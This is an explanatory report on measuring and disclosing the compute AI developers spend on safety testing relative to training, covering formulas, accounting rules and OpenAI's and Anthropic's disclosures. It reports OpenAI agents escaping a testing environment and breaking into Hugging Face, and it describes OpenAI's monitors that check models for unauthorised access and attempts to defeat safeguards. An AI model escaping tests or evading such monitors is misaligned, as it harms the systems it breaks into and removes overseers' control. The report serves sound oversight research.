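# Disclosing the compute spent on safety testing, relative to training, as a sign of an AI developer's diligence

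## What the testing ratio is and why outsiders might want it

The testing ratio is the compute an AI developer spends testing a model for safety, divided by the compute it spends training that model. Leading developers seldom publish either number. If they published the ratio, regulators, customers and researchers might get some sense of how hard a company looked for danger before releasing a model. How much they would learn depends on what the company counts and who checks it.

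### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the amount of calculation a piece of work takes. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or in chip-time, such as GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one specialised processor running for an hour. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert chip counts to a common unit. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, expresses each developer's capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

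Suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its responses. The developer splits text into word fragments called tokens and runs them through the model, while software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Training on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 60% of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists this threshold among several legal provisions on compute.

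After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the model answers users' questions one token at a time, a process called inference. Each token takes about 200 billion operations, a third as many as in training, because the software no longer has to calculate adjustments to the parameters. The difference in the number of tokens is much larger. A test of 10,000 questions, with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for each, uses 100 million tokens, compared with 10 trillion in training. The test therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one part in 300,000 of the training compute.

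Most safety tests are inference of this sort. Testers give tasks to a finished or nearly finished model and record what it does. Sometimes they also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on a narrow task, to find out what a determined misuser could get from it. This is technically training, but it usually takes far less compute than the original run.

### Kinds of safety test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Companies use the results to decide what protections a model needs. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk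 and the company would need new protections. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat counts as "High" capability, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. A red-teamer may spend days rewording a forbidden request until the model complies, or use a second model to produce thousands of rewordings. The second method uses far more compute and far less human time.

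Other tests look at how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. Testers might put it in a simulated office, give it a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, and count how often it breaks the rule. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign in support of the AI Act, calls these tendencies "propensities" and lets companies define risk levels partly by them.

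All of these tests depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a hacking exercise on the first try may pass with a better prompt, a tool for running code, longer reasoning or twenty more tries. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model could do with more effort. Signatories of the Code must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" and match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's grading of AI companies on safety. Examples include changing how much compute the model uses while it answers, adding tools, and fine-tuning. Only seven of the twelve company policies in METR's survey include an intention to elicit full capability.

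### The effort behind a result

Suppose a company reports that its model solved 4% of a set of hacking exercises, well under the company's threshold. From the score alone, an outsider cannot tell whether the model is poor at hacking or the testers allowed only one attempt per exercise and cut the reasoning short.

If the testers in the imaginary example above allow 100 attempts at each of the 10,000 questions, and ten times as much reasoning per attempt, the compute rises a thousandfold, to about one part in 300 of training. A short public summary could describe either version as a test with 10,000 questions. The company also has some reason to prefer the smaller version, since it is more likely to produce a low score, which would spare the company the expense and delay of extra safeguards.

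Outsiders cannot judge a developer's diligence about safety from its published policies alone. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks had become more complete but "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority".

Outsiders who investigate a developer directly face other limits. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The two sides had agreed on seven questions beforehand, and the investigators could not query the main model involved. Even this narrow investigation used about $400,000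 worth of inference tokens, which OpenAI paid for, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

Giving evaluators more access does not always mean that the public learns more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a good deal of internal evidence and could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The testing ratio alone would reveal neither the size of the training run nor the content of the tests, so a company would find it harder to justify keeping it secret.

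### The case for publishing the ratio

Compute is easier to measure than most kinds of effort because it can be counted in chip-hours, while nobody has a good unit for a testing team's care or ingenuity. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the United Nations, lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

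Companies already keep many of the necessary records. Engineers who share a large cluster of chips need to know which job is running where. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their hardware, as Epoch AI notes, so a cloud provider has its own record of the total compute used. The ratio's denominator is training compute, and Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies know this figure for each model and could publish it right away.

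Compute is also expensive, so a large figure is harder to dismiss as talk. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development. One per cent of that total would be $89 million. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that customers, capability research and safety work also compete for the same chips. A company that runs a test for another week therefore gives up a week of something else on those machines.

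The recent push to publish compute figures has focused on the pace of AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI, and days later the company released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers compute allocation among other things. In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. This proposal, VCAD for short, would let companies prove that they had slowed down. The testing ratio would use the same kind of records more narrowly, to judge how thoroughly a company tested a particular model.

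### First doubts

The ratio measures how much compute goes into testing, which is an imperfect guide to how much the developer learns. A developer could run a badly designed test a million times and learn little more than it did from the first thousand runs. Some informative tests use hardly any compute. METR describes "uplift trials" in which Anthropic tested how much access to its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices with biological tasks. In such a trial, the participants' time probably costs far more than the compute.

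More compute may also be a poor substitute for deeper access to the model. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries it could make, and the size of the neural network it used to analyse the answers, which was their measure of compute. Queries and compute mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, but access to the model's internal workings was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Their measure of compute differs from the number of test runs, so the result applies only loosely here, but it gives a reason to doubt that any single resource can indicate the quality of a test.

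It is also hard to say where testing ends. A run of coding exercises can provide results for a safety report and also help the product team see what to improve. In reinforcement learning, now a common stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Those attempts are inference, as test runs are. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they try to separate work that makes models more capable from other work. They conclude that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work. The equivalent caution here would be to leave doubtful runs out of testing compute, though this would understate what some careful companies do.

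Finally, the company itself writes the definitions, labels the jobs and adds up the hours, and it would like the total to look good. This is why Lifland insists on auditors. Anthropic has said that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures such as its compute allocation, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

### Testing, safety research and monitoring

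Public debate tends to conflate the compute used for safety testing, safety research and monitoring. A company might worry that its model could help people write malware. Before release, it uses testing compute to give the model a thousand hacking exercises and try to talk it past its refusals. Its researchers use safety research compute to train dozens of small models and see whether a new method makes refusals harder to break. That research may benefit a model two years away while revealing nothing about the one due out next month. After release, the company uses monitoring compute to run a classifier, a smaller program that reads customers' conversations as they happen and blocks those that look like attempts to write malware.

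The three amounts change for different reasons. Monitoring grows with use, so if a company's customers double, its monitoring compute will roughly double too, even if its testers do nothing new. Monitoring also covers the company's own AI agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. Safety research grows with the number and size of the experiments researchers want to run. Only testing compute reflects how much a company has examined a given model, and it is seldom reported separately.

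VCAD, at least in its first form, would not reveal the testing ratio either. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a method for these disclosures that counts evaluations as internal inference, along with the company's coding agents and the practice attempts of reinforcement learning. The paper's made-up example of a published disclosure has no separate line for testing, though it lists safeguard classifiers at 4% of all compute and research that does little for capabilities at another 4%.

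The best-known real figures also cover safety research rather than safety testing. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute, which Gan cites, was for research on aligning superintelligent AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety research took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026. According to IT之家, that estimate leaves out compute for safety classifiers and for work that improves safety and capability together. The 6% also has a different denominator from a testing ratio, because it is a share of the compute for all of the company's AI research and development that week, while a testing ratio uses the compute that went into training one model.

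## What goes into the two halves of the ratio

A rough testing ratio requires only the number of tokens a company used to train a model and the number it used to test it. To publish a proper figure, the company also has to decide which computations count as training and which count as testing. Those decisions can change the ratio far more than extra testing would.

### A formula for the simple case

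When a model processes a token, the chips multiply a number by each parameter and add the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token to run. Training adds a backward calculation that works out how each parameter should change. This takes about 4N more operations, which brings the total to about 6N per token, or about 6ND for a model trained on D tokens.

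Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for any one token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters.

If testers run the finished model on T tokens, counting both the text it reads and the text it writes, then:

testing ratio ≈ 2NT / 6ND = T / 3D

The model's size, N, cancels out of the ratio because testing compute and training compute both grow in proportion to it.

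Suppose a model is trained on 20 trillion tokens (D). Testers give it 1,000 tasks, with 100 attempts at each. Each attempt runs to 1 million tokens, enough for a long session of running commands and reading the output, so the tests use 100 billion tokens in total. Dividing that by 3D, or 60 trillion, gives a testing ratio of about 0.17%. To reach 1%, the testers would need 600 billion tokens, or six test programmes of this size.

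A lot of testing can therefore amount to well below 1% of training compute. If a company published both the ratio and the number of test tokens, competitors could use the same formula to estimate how much data it had trained on, which many companies prefer to keep secret.

### Costs missing from the formula

Reinforcement learning adds to the denominator. Generating an attempt at a task takes about 2N operations per token, and training the model on that attempt, if the developer does so, takes another 6N, so each token can require up to 8N. If the model in the example generated and trained on 5 trillion such tokens after its initial training, its training compute would rise by a third, and the same tests would come to 0.125% of training compute instead of 0.17%.

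Most of the other missing compute belongs in the numerator. Some of it goes to attention, in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. The 2N rule ignores these comparisons, which is reasonable for a short question but not for a long transcript. In a plain design with 100 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, and about 120 billion parameters, the comparisons over a million-token transcript would take about eight times as many operations as everything else. Engineers have developed forms of attention that need less compute, so the real multiple is often much smaller, but tests with long transcripts still tend to use more compute than the 2N rule gives.

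Many testers also use a second model to grade the answers. If the grader is as large as the model under test and reads every transcript in full, grading roughly doubles the compute used for the test. In automated red-teaming, the model that writes the attacks adds its own tokens. When testers fine-tune the model, each token takes 6N operations rather than 2N, where N is the number of parameters, so it counts as three test tokens.

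### Operations, chip-hours and different chips

The formula counts operations, but companies often record chip-hours. The two can diverge because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that developers get 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pre-training, the long first stage of training. They assume a lower rate for reinforcement learning because it consists largely of inference, as safety testing does. If a company's tests used its chips half as efficiently as its training did, a ratio of 0.17% in operations would be 0.33% in chip-hours.

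Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for converting between types of chip, based on how many 8-bit operations per second each is specified to perform. By this measure, one of Nvidia's GB200s is equivalent to 2.53 of its older H100s, and one of Amazon's Trainium2s is equivalent to about 0.66 of an H100.

Converting chip-hours to a common unit can change the ratio a great deal. If a company trains a model for 1 million hours on GB200s and tests it for 100,000 hours on Trainium2s, the testing ratio is 10% in raw chip-hours but about 2.6% in H100-equivalents. Even the second figure is approximate, because inference speed often depends more on a chip's memory than on its arithmetic. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion rates along with their compute figures, so that readers can redo the calculation.

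### The final run as denominator

Dividing safety-testing compute by the released model's training compute works for questions about a single product, because it compares the effort of testing the model with the effort of making it.

The ratio needs a rule for updates, because developers often release a new version after a little more training on an existing base model. If the base took 100 units of compute, the update took 2, and the tests took 0.2, the testing ratio is 10% of the update's compute but only about 0.2% of the compute for the update and base together. Denain and Wu count a shared base only once, which makes sense when adding up a company's total compute. The testing ratio should include the base's full compute for every release, because otherwise minor updates would appear far better tested than major new models.

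### Research compute as denominator

A company could instead divide by all the compute it uses for research and development, as Anthropic did for its 6% estimate of safety research. A good reason to do this is that developers train many models they never release, and some of these could be dangerous if staff or internal AI agents use them. Tests of these models don't fit naturally into a ratio about a single release, but they can be counted as part of research as a whole.

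Developers usually use several times as much compute for research as for the final training run. Writing for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu compared the two at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate for 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research compute spending from the documents published for the companies' January 2026 listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They then estimated the number of operations in the final runs and converted it to dollars at an assumed $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

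| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

The estimates are uncertain, especially MiniMax's, which depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. Z.ai's research figure covers only the computing it bought from outside suppliers, so final runs may have been a smaller part of its total. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

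Even so, the differences are large enough to distort a comparison. If each of the three companies tested its models with 1% as much compute as it used for final training, testing would take about 0.10% of research compute at OpenAI, 0.12% at Z.ai and 0.23% at MiniMax. MiniMax would look more than twice as diligent as OpenAI only because it used less of its research compute for experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what works and skip some of the exploration. But they have data on only three companies, and Z.ai does not clearly fit the pattern.

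### All company compute as denominator

The broadest denominator is all the compute the company uses, including what it uses to serve customers. With this denominator, the ratio falls whenever customers use the product more, even if safety testing stays the same.

It is also hard to say which compute belongs to a company. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the compute. Counting or excluding this compute could change the estimates for the two companies by around 10% to 25%. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get their chips from parent companies that also use AI for advertising and other business, so it is unclear from outside how much of the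 compute belongs to the labs.

### Deciding what counts as testing

The numerator is harder to define, because many jobs on a company's cluster serve more than one purpose.

A company might run 1,000 hacking tasks to see whether its model is dangerous, and then train the model on its successful attempts. The training belongs in the denominator, but the attempts could go in either half. It seems fair to call them testing if the safety team needed them for a decision about release. But if the product team would have run them anyway, the company made no extra effort for safety. In their proposal for compute disclosures, Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, none of these attempts would count as safety testing.

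Some tests labeled as safety tests also measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlated closely with both general capability and training compute. A company that runs such a benchmark may learn mainly that its new model is more capable than the last one. This objection is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as bioweapons knowledge, because testers expect those scores to rise as models improve and want to know when they cross a threshold.

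The compute used to run a reward model can count toward either half of the ratio. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, so that the developer can reinforce the good ones. That compute counts as training, even when the score depends on whether the model refused a harmful request. If testers later use the same reward model to grade red-teaming results, the compute for that run counts as testing.

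For misuse classifiers, testing compute includes only pre-release attempts to bypass them, which may take a tiny fraction of the compute the company uses to build and run them.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is mostly research. Researchers may train large tools to find out how models represent ideas such as deception, with no particular release in mind. But if they use a finished tool to check whether an upcoming model can detect that it is being tested, they are testing that model. In all these cases, it helps to ask whether the job examined a particular model or its safeguards, and whether the result could have affected the decision to release it.

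### How Westover and Sheffield draw the line

Westover and Sheffield developed their classification for a different purpose, a cap on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They want to define "capabilities activities" so that restricting them would slow AI progress, even if companies reframed their work to avoid the label. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify most cases.

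The simplest definition that meets these requirements would count everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition that lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety. It also allows outside access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest removing one or both of these if auditors find the boundaries too hard to apply.

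They prefer false positives to false negatives because false negatives weaken the cap more. If an auditor wrongly counts a harmless project as capability work, the company has somewhat less compute for other things. If the auditor wrongly exempts a project that speeds up AI development, the cap fails to limit the work it was meant to limit, and other companies can get exemptions the same way.

The same caution applies to the testing ratio. A company that leaves out of the numerator jobs that may not count as safety testing could list them separately, so that readers who disagree can add them back.

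But another of Westover and Sheffield's principles does not suit this ratio. They treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, since misclassifying them would hardly affect the pace of AI. Safety testing may itself use very little compute. The 100-billion-token programme described earlier took only 0.17% as much compute as training, so one other job of that size, wrongly counted as testing, would double the ratio.

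### One company, nine ratios

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with a made-up company, which shows how far the choices can stretch a single set of facts. Out of 100 units of compute, the company uses 19 to serve customers, 2 for customer use that feeds back into training, 4 for safeguard classifiers, 64 for capabilities research, 4 for other research, and 7 sit idle. (A caption to their chart describes the 2 units as part of the 19, but the total reaches 100 only if they are separate.)

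The illustration has no figures for final training or safety testing, so these are invented. The final training run takes 6.4 units, which is a tenth of capabilities research and close to the share that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI. Safety testing takes 0.5 of the 4 units assigned to other research.

| Numerator | Divided by the final run (6.4) | Divided by all research (68) | Divided by all compute (100) |
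|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing (0.5) | 7.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| All non-capabilities research, including testing (4) | 62.5% | 5.9% | 4% |
| The same, plus safeguard classifiers (8) | 125% | 11.8% | 8% |

The company could truthfully report anything from 0.5% to 125% for the same tests, as long as it described the figure accurately. Only the 7.8% is a testing ratio in the sense used here. Widening the numerator from testing to all non-capabilities research and classifiers multiplies the result by 16, and narrowing the denominator from all compute to the final run multiplies it by nearly 16 again.

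The ratio also depends on the period it covers. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, but a final training run can last for months, and much of the testing comes near the end. In the two weeks before a release, a company might do a lot of testing and hardly any training. To calculate the ratio for one model, someone would have to add up that model's jobs across many disclosures.

The company's ratio could also rise because it trained less. In a second version of the illustration, the company slows down and cuts capabilities research to 19 units. If the final run were still a tenth of that, it would take 1.9 units, and the same 0.5 units of testing would equal 26% of the final run. The company may be safer, but it has not tested its model any more thoroughly.

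### A real project's full account

Developers rarely publish enough detail for an outsider to attempt these calculations. An unusually complete account exists for Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters that the French AI lab Kyutai built over nine months. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analysed Kyutai's logs of 3,534 training runs and calculated the GPU-hours for each by multiplying its duration by the number of GPUs. The whole project, including the text model on which Kyutai built Moshi, used about 3 million GPU-hours.

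One of their two breakdowns splits the compute within each run into training (90%), validation (2.8%) and evaluation (7.2%). Validation means periodically checking, on data held back from training, that the model is still improving. Evaluation means running the model on a test set at intervals, scoring its output and saving samples for people to judge.

The other breakdown covers the purpose of each run:

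| Purpose | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Design and tuning | 71% |
| Debugging and failed runs | almost 14% |
| Ablation studies and safety analyses | 11% |
| Training the final models | under 4% |

In an ablation study, researchers change or remove one part of a model and retrain it to find out how much that part contributes.

The two breakdowns overlap. If Kyutai evaluated a model in the middle of an ablation run, that compute is included in both the 7.2% for evaluation and the 11% for ablations and safety analyses, so adding the two percentages would count it twice. The breakdown within runs also excludes the text model, which accounted for 14% of the project's compute.

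Neither percentage measures safety testing. The periodic evaluations mainly helped Kyutai follow the progress of training. The 11% comes mostly from ablations that repeated compute-intensive pre-training, and López-Rauhut and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the safety analyses. Kyutai could still accurately say that "ablation studies and safety analyses" took about three times as much compute as training the final model, and a casual reader might take that as a sign of an unusually strong commitment to safety.

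Moshi's final training was an unusually small part of the project. López-Rauhut and colleagues compare its share with those of two families of openly released language models. Training the final version of BLOOM took 31% of the project's compute, counting only the work done on one cluster. Training the final versions of an early generation of OLMo models accounted for two thirds of the project's environmental impact, a rough guide to compute. For the latest generation, the final runs took 18% of the compute.

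Some of the variation comes from how new the work is. Kyutai's text model followed a well-known design, and its final run took about 15% of its total compute. The main speech model needed much more exploration, and its final run took about 2.5%. Record-keeping also contributes to the variation. Kyutai was a new lab and built Moshi from scratch, so its logs cover nearly all the research behind the model. An established lab draws on years of earlier projects, and nobody can say exactly where the research for its latest model began. This uncertainty is another reason to prefer the final run as the denominator, even though it leaves out so much of the compute.

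### Rules for counting

Most existing work on compute accounting concerns legal thresholds like the EU's, which give developers a reason to keep their official compute count low. A developer that wants a high ratio of testing to training compute also has a reason to keep its training count low, so many of the accounting rules developed for thresholds are useful here too.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* sets out seven principles. The broadest is that developers should count all the compute they use in a project, including data preparation, discarded branches and the training of any "teacher" model whose answers they use to train the new one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, the more powerful model that served as V3's teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an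 industry group, recommends a narrower count that covers only end-to-end training and excludes discarded branches. According to the paper, this would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work.

For the testing ratio, a rule on teacher models seems essential, since a company could otherwise shrink its denominator by moving the compute-heavy training into a separate model. Counting every discarded branch is more debatable, because it would bring the figure for the final run close to research compute, with the comparison problems already described.

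The second principle exempts models and datasets that a developer obtains free from others. The paper suggests an exception for anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting the compute already used to train it. The exemption makes sense for a threshold but would be awkward in a testing ratio. A small company that fine-tuned someone else's open model would count very little training compute, so even a modest set of tests could give it a ratio above 100%.

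Under the third principle, developers may leave out activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, provided that these do not also make the model more capable. The paper's three examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of the training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Developers would have to justify each exemption in a report that auditors could check. The list of exemptions would be a good starting point for the numerator, after removing the filtering and fine-tuning, which are not testing.

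Two more principles are that the report should be itemised and that developers may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available. For instance, a developer that pays to use another company's model as a grader will know the price but not the compute, and would have to estimate the compute from the price. Similarly, when outside evaluators query a model on the developer's servers, the developer can log the compute, but it may know nothing about the graders and attack models that the evaluators run on their own machines.

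The sixth principle is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because data from human workers is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. The same is true of human and automated red-teaming, so a company that published how much it spent on testing, as well as how much compute it used, would get some credit for its human testers.

The last principle is to update the standards regularly as the technology changes. The T/(3D) formula, for example, works best for a model that learns almost entirely from a fixed body of text, and becomes less accurate as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

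## What AI companies have disclosed

The best-known public figures on safety compute come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The closest either company has come to giving a figure for safety testing is a remark about how OpenAI used some of its chips over two and a half weeks in summer 2026.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

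The phrase "secured to date" limits OpenAI's pledge to a fifth of the compute that the company already had, or had arranged to get, by July 2023. Chips it bought or rented later do not add to the amount.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never had a clear method for calculating its share. One person familiar with the team's work said the pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or even, for example, 1% or 2% for the first three years, with most of the compute left for the fourth. Kahn gives no figure for what the team received.

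An invented example shows how much the reading matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and ran them for the next four years. At 20% a year, the team would have 20,000 chips throughout. At 5% a year, it would have 5,000. If the company's total number of chips tripled every year, either amount would soon become a small share of the whole:

| Year | Total chips | Share at 20,000 chips | Share at 5,000 chips |
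|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300,000 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900,000 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Waiting would further reduce the share of the company's compute needed to meet the pledge. Under the 5% interpretation, the company owes 20,000 chip-years. If it provided all of them in the fourth year, they would take up about 0.7% of that year's compute.

### What happened to the pledge

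About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. These sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

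The sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. One said the team had struggled from the beginning. Leike gave a similar account under his own name after resigning in May 2024, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The company did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

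Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators in a letter that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it.

The original announcement gives this reading some support, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also introduced the team and the compute together, and said the purpose was to solve superintelligence alignment, the problem of making AI systems much smarter than humans do what people intend. "AI safety" is far broader and could include tests of current models and perhaps even the classifiers that block misuse, which would make 20% much easier to reach.

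The four-year period ends in July 2027. Kahn's reporting is good evidence that the Superalignment team was short of compute in its first ten months, but it cannot show whether OpenAI will meet the broader commitment described in the letter. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured as of July 2023, how much it has since used for safety, and what work it counted as safety.

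### The cost of monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20% figure, this time for monitoring its own models. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on August 7 it found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own.

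OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company set up in response. Detectors examine the model's internal activity for every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute. The investigators check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. When an alert is in the most serious category, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

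OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, but says the figure varies substantially between workloads. This is probably because the detectors run all the time while the investigators run only when something looks wrong, so a workload with many suspicious events would take more compute to monitor.

The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, use tools. For Astra, it also covers all inference with tools, whatever the purpose. OpenAI had previously focused on internal use of its leading models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs.

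The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it now monitors. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out how much compute the monitoring uses in total. The monitors would use the equivalent of another 2% of the company's compute if monitored inference made up 10% of it, and another 10% if monitored inference made up half.

The system also monitors safety tests, which uses some of its compute. If a test takes 1,000 GPU-hours, the monitors might use another 200. This monitoring helps stop a model from escaping during the test, which is a real concern after the Hugging Face break-in, but it does not make the test more thorough. A company that counted it as testing compute could raise its testing ratio by a fifth without running more tests.

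OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring cannot be compared with its 20% figure from 2023. The 2023 figure was a pledge to devote 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by a particular date to alignment research. The monitoring figure is an estimate of the compute used to run monitoring, as a share of the inference being monitored. OpenAI could reach either figure while devoting no compute to the other activity.

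Outside reactions focused on the slowdown that OpenAI announced at the same time. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and said a lab should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than wait for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said its length and strength would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify. OpenAI brought in outside organisations, including METR, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but not the resources used for monitoring.

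### Where the chips went after the Astra restrictions

OpenAI released more data on September 6, three days after it launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a chart of the GPUs the company allocated to reinforcement learning on different models over the summer.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then brought it back with tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply. On August 7, because of evidence about Astra's hacking ability, the company limited work on that model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decrease.

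OpenAI gives only percentages, but rough shares can be calculated from them. The other models' 17.2% rise in GPUs offset 85% of the 59.2% fall for Astra-class models, so the other models must have started with nearly three times as many GPUs (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2 ≈ 2.9). Astra-class models therefore went from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

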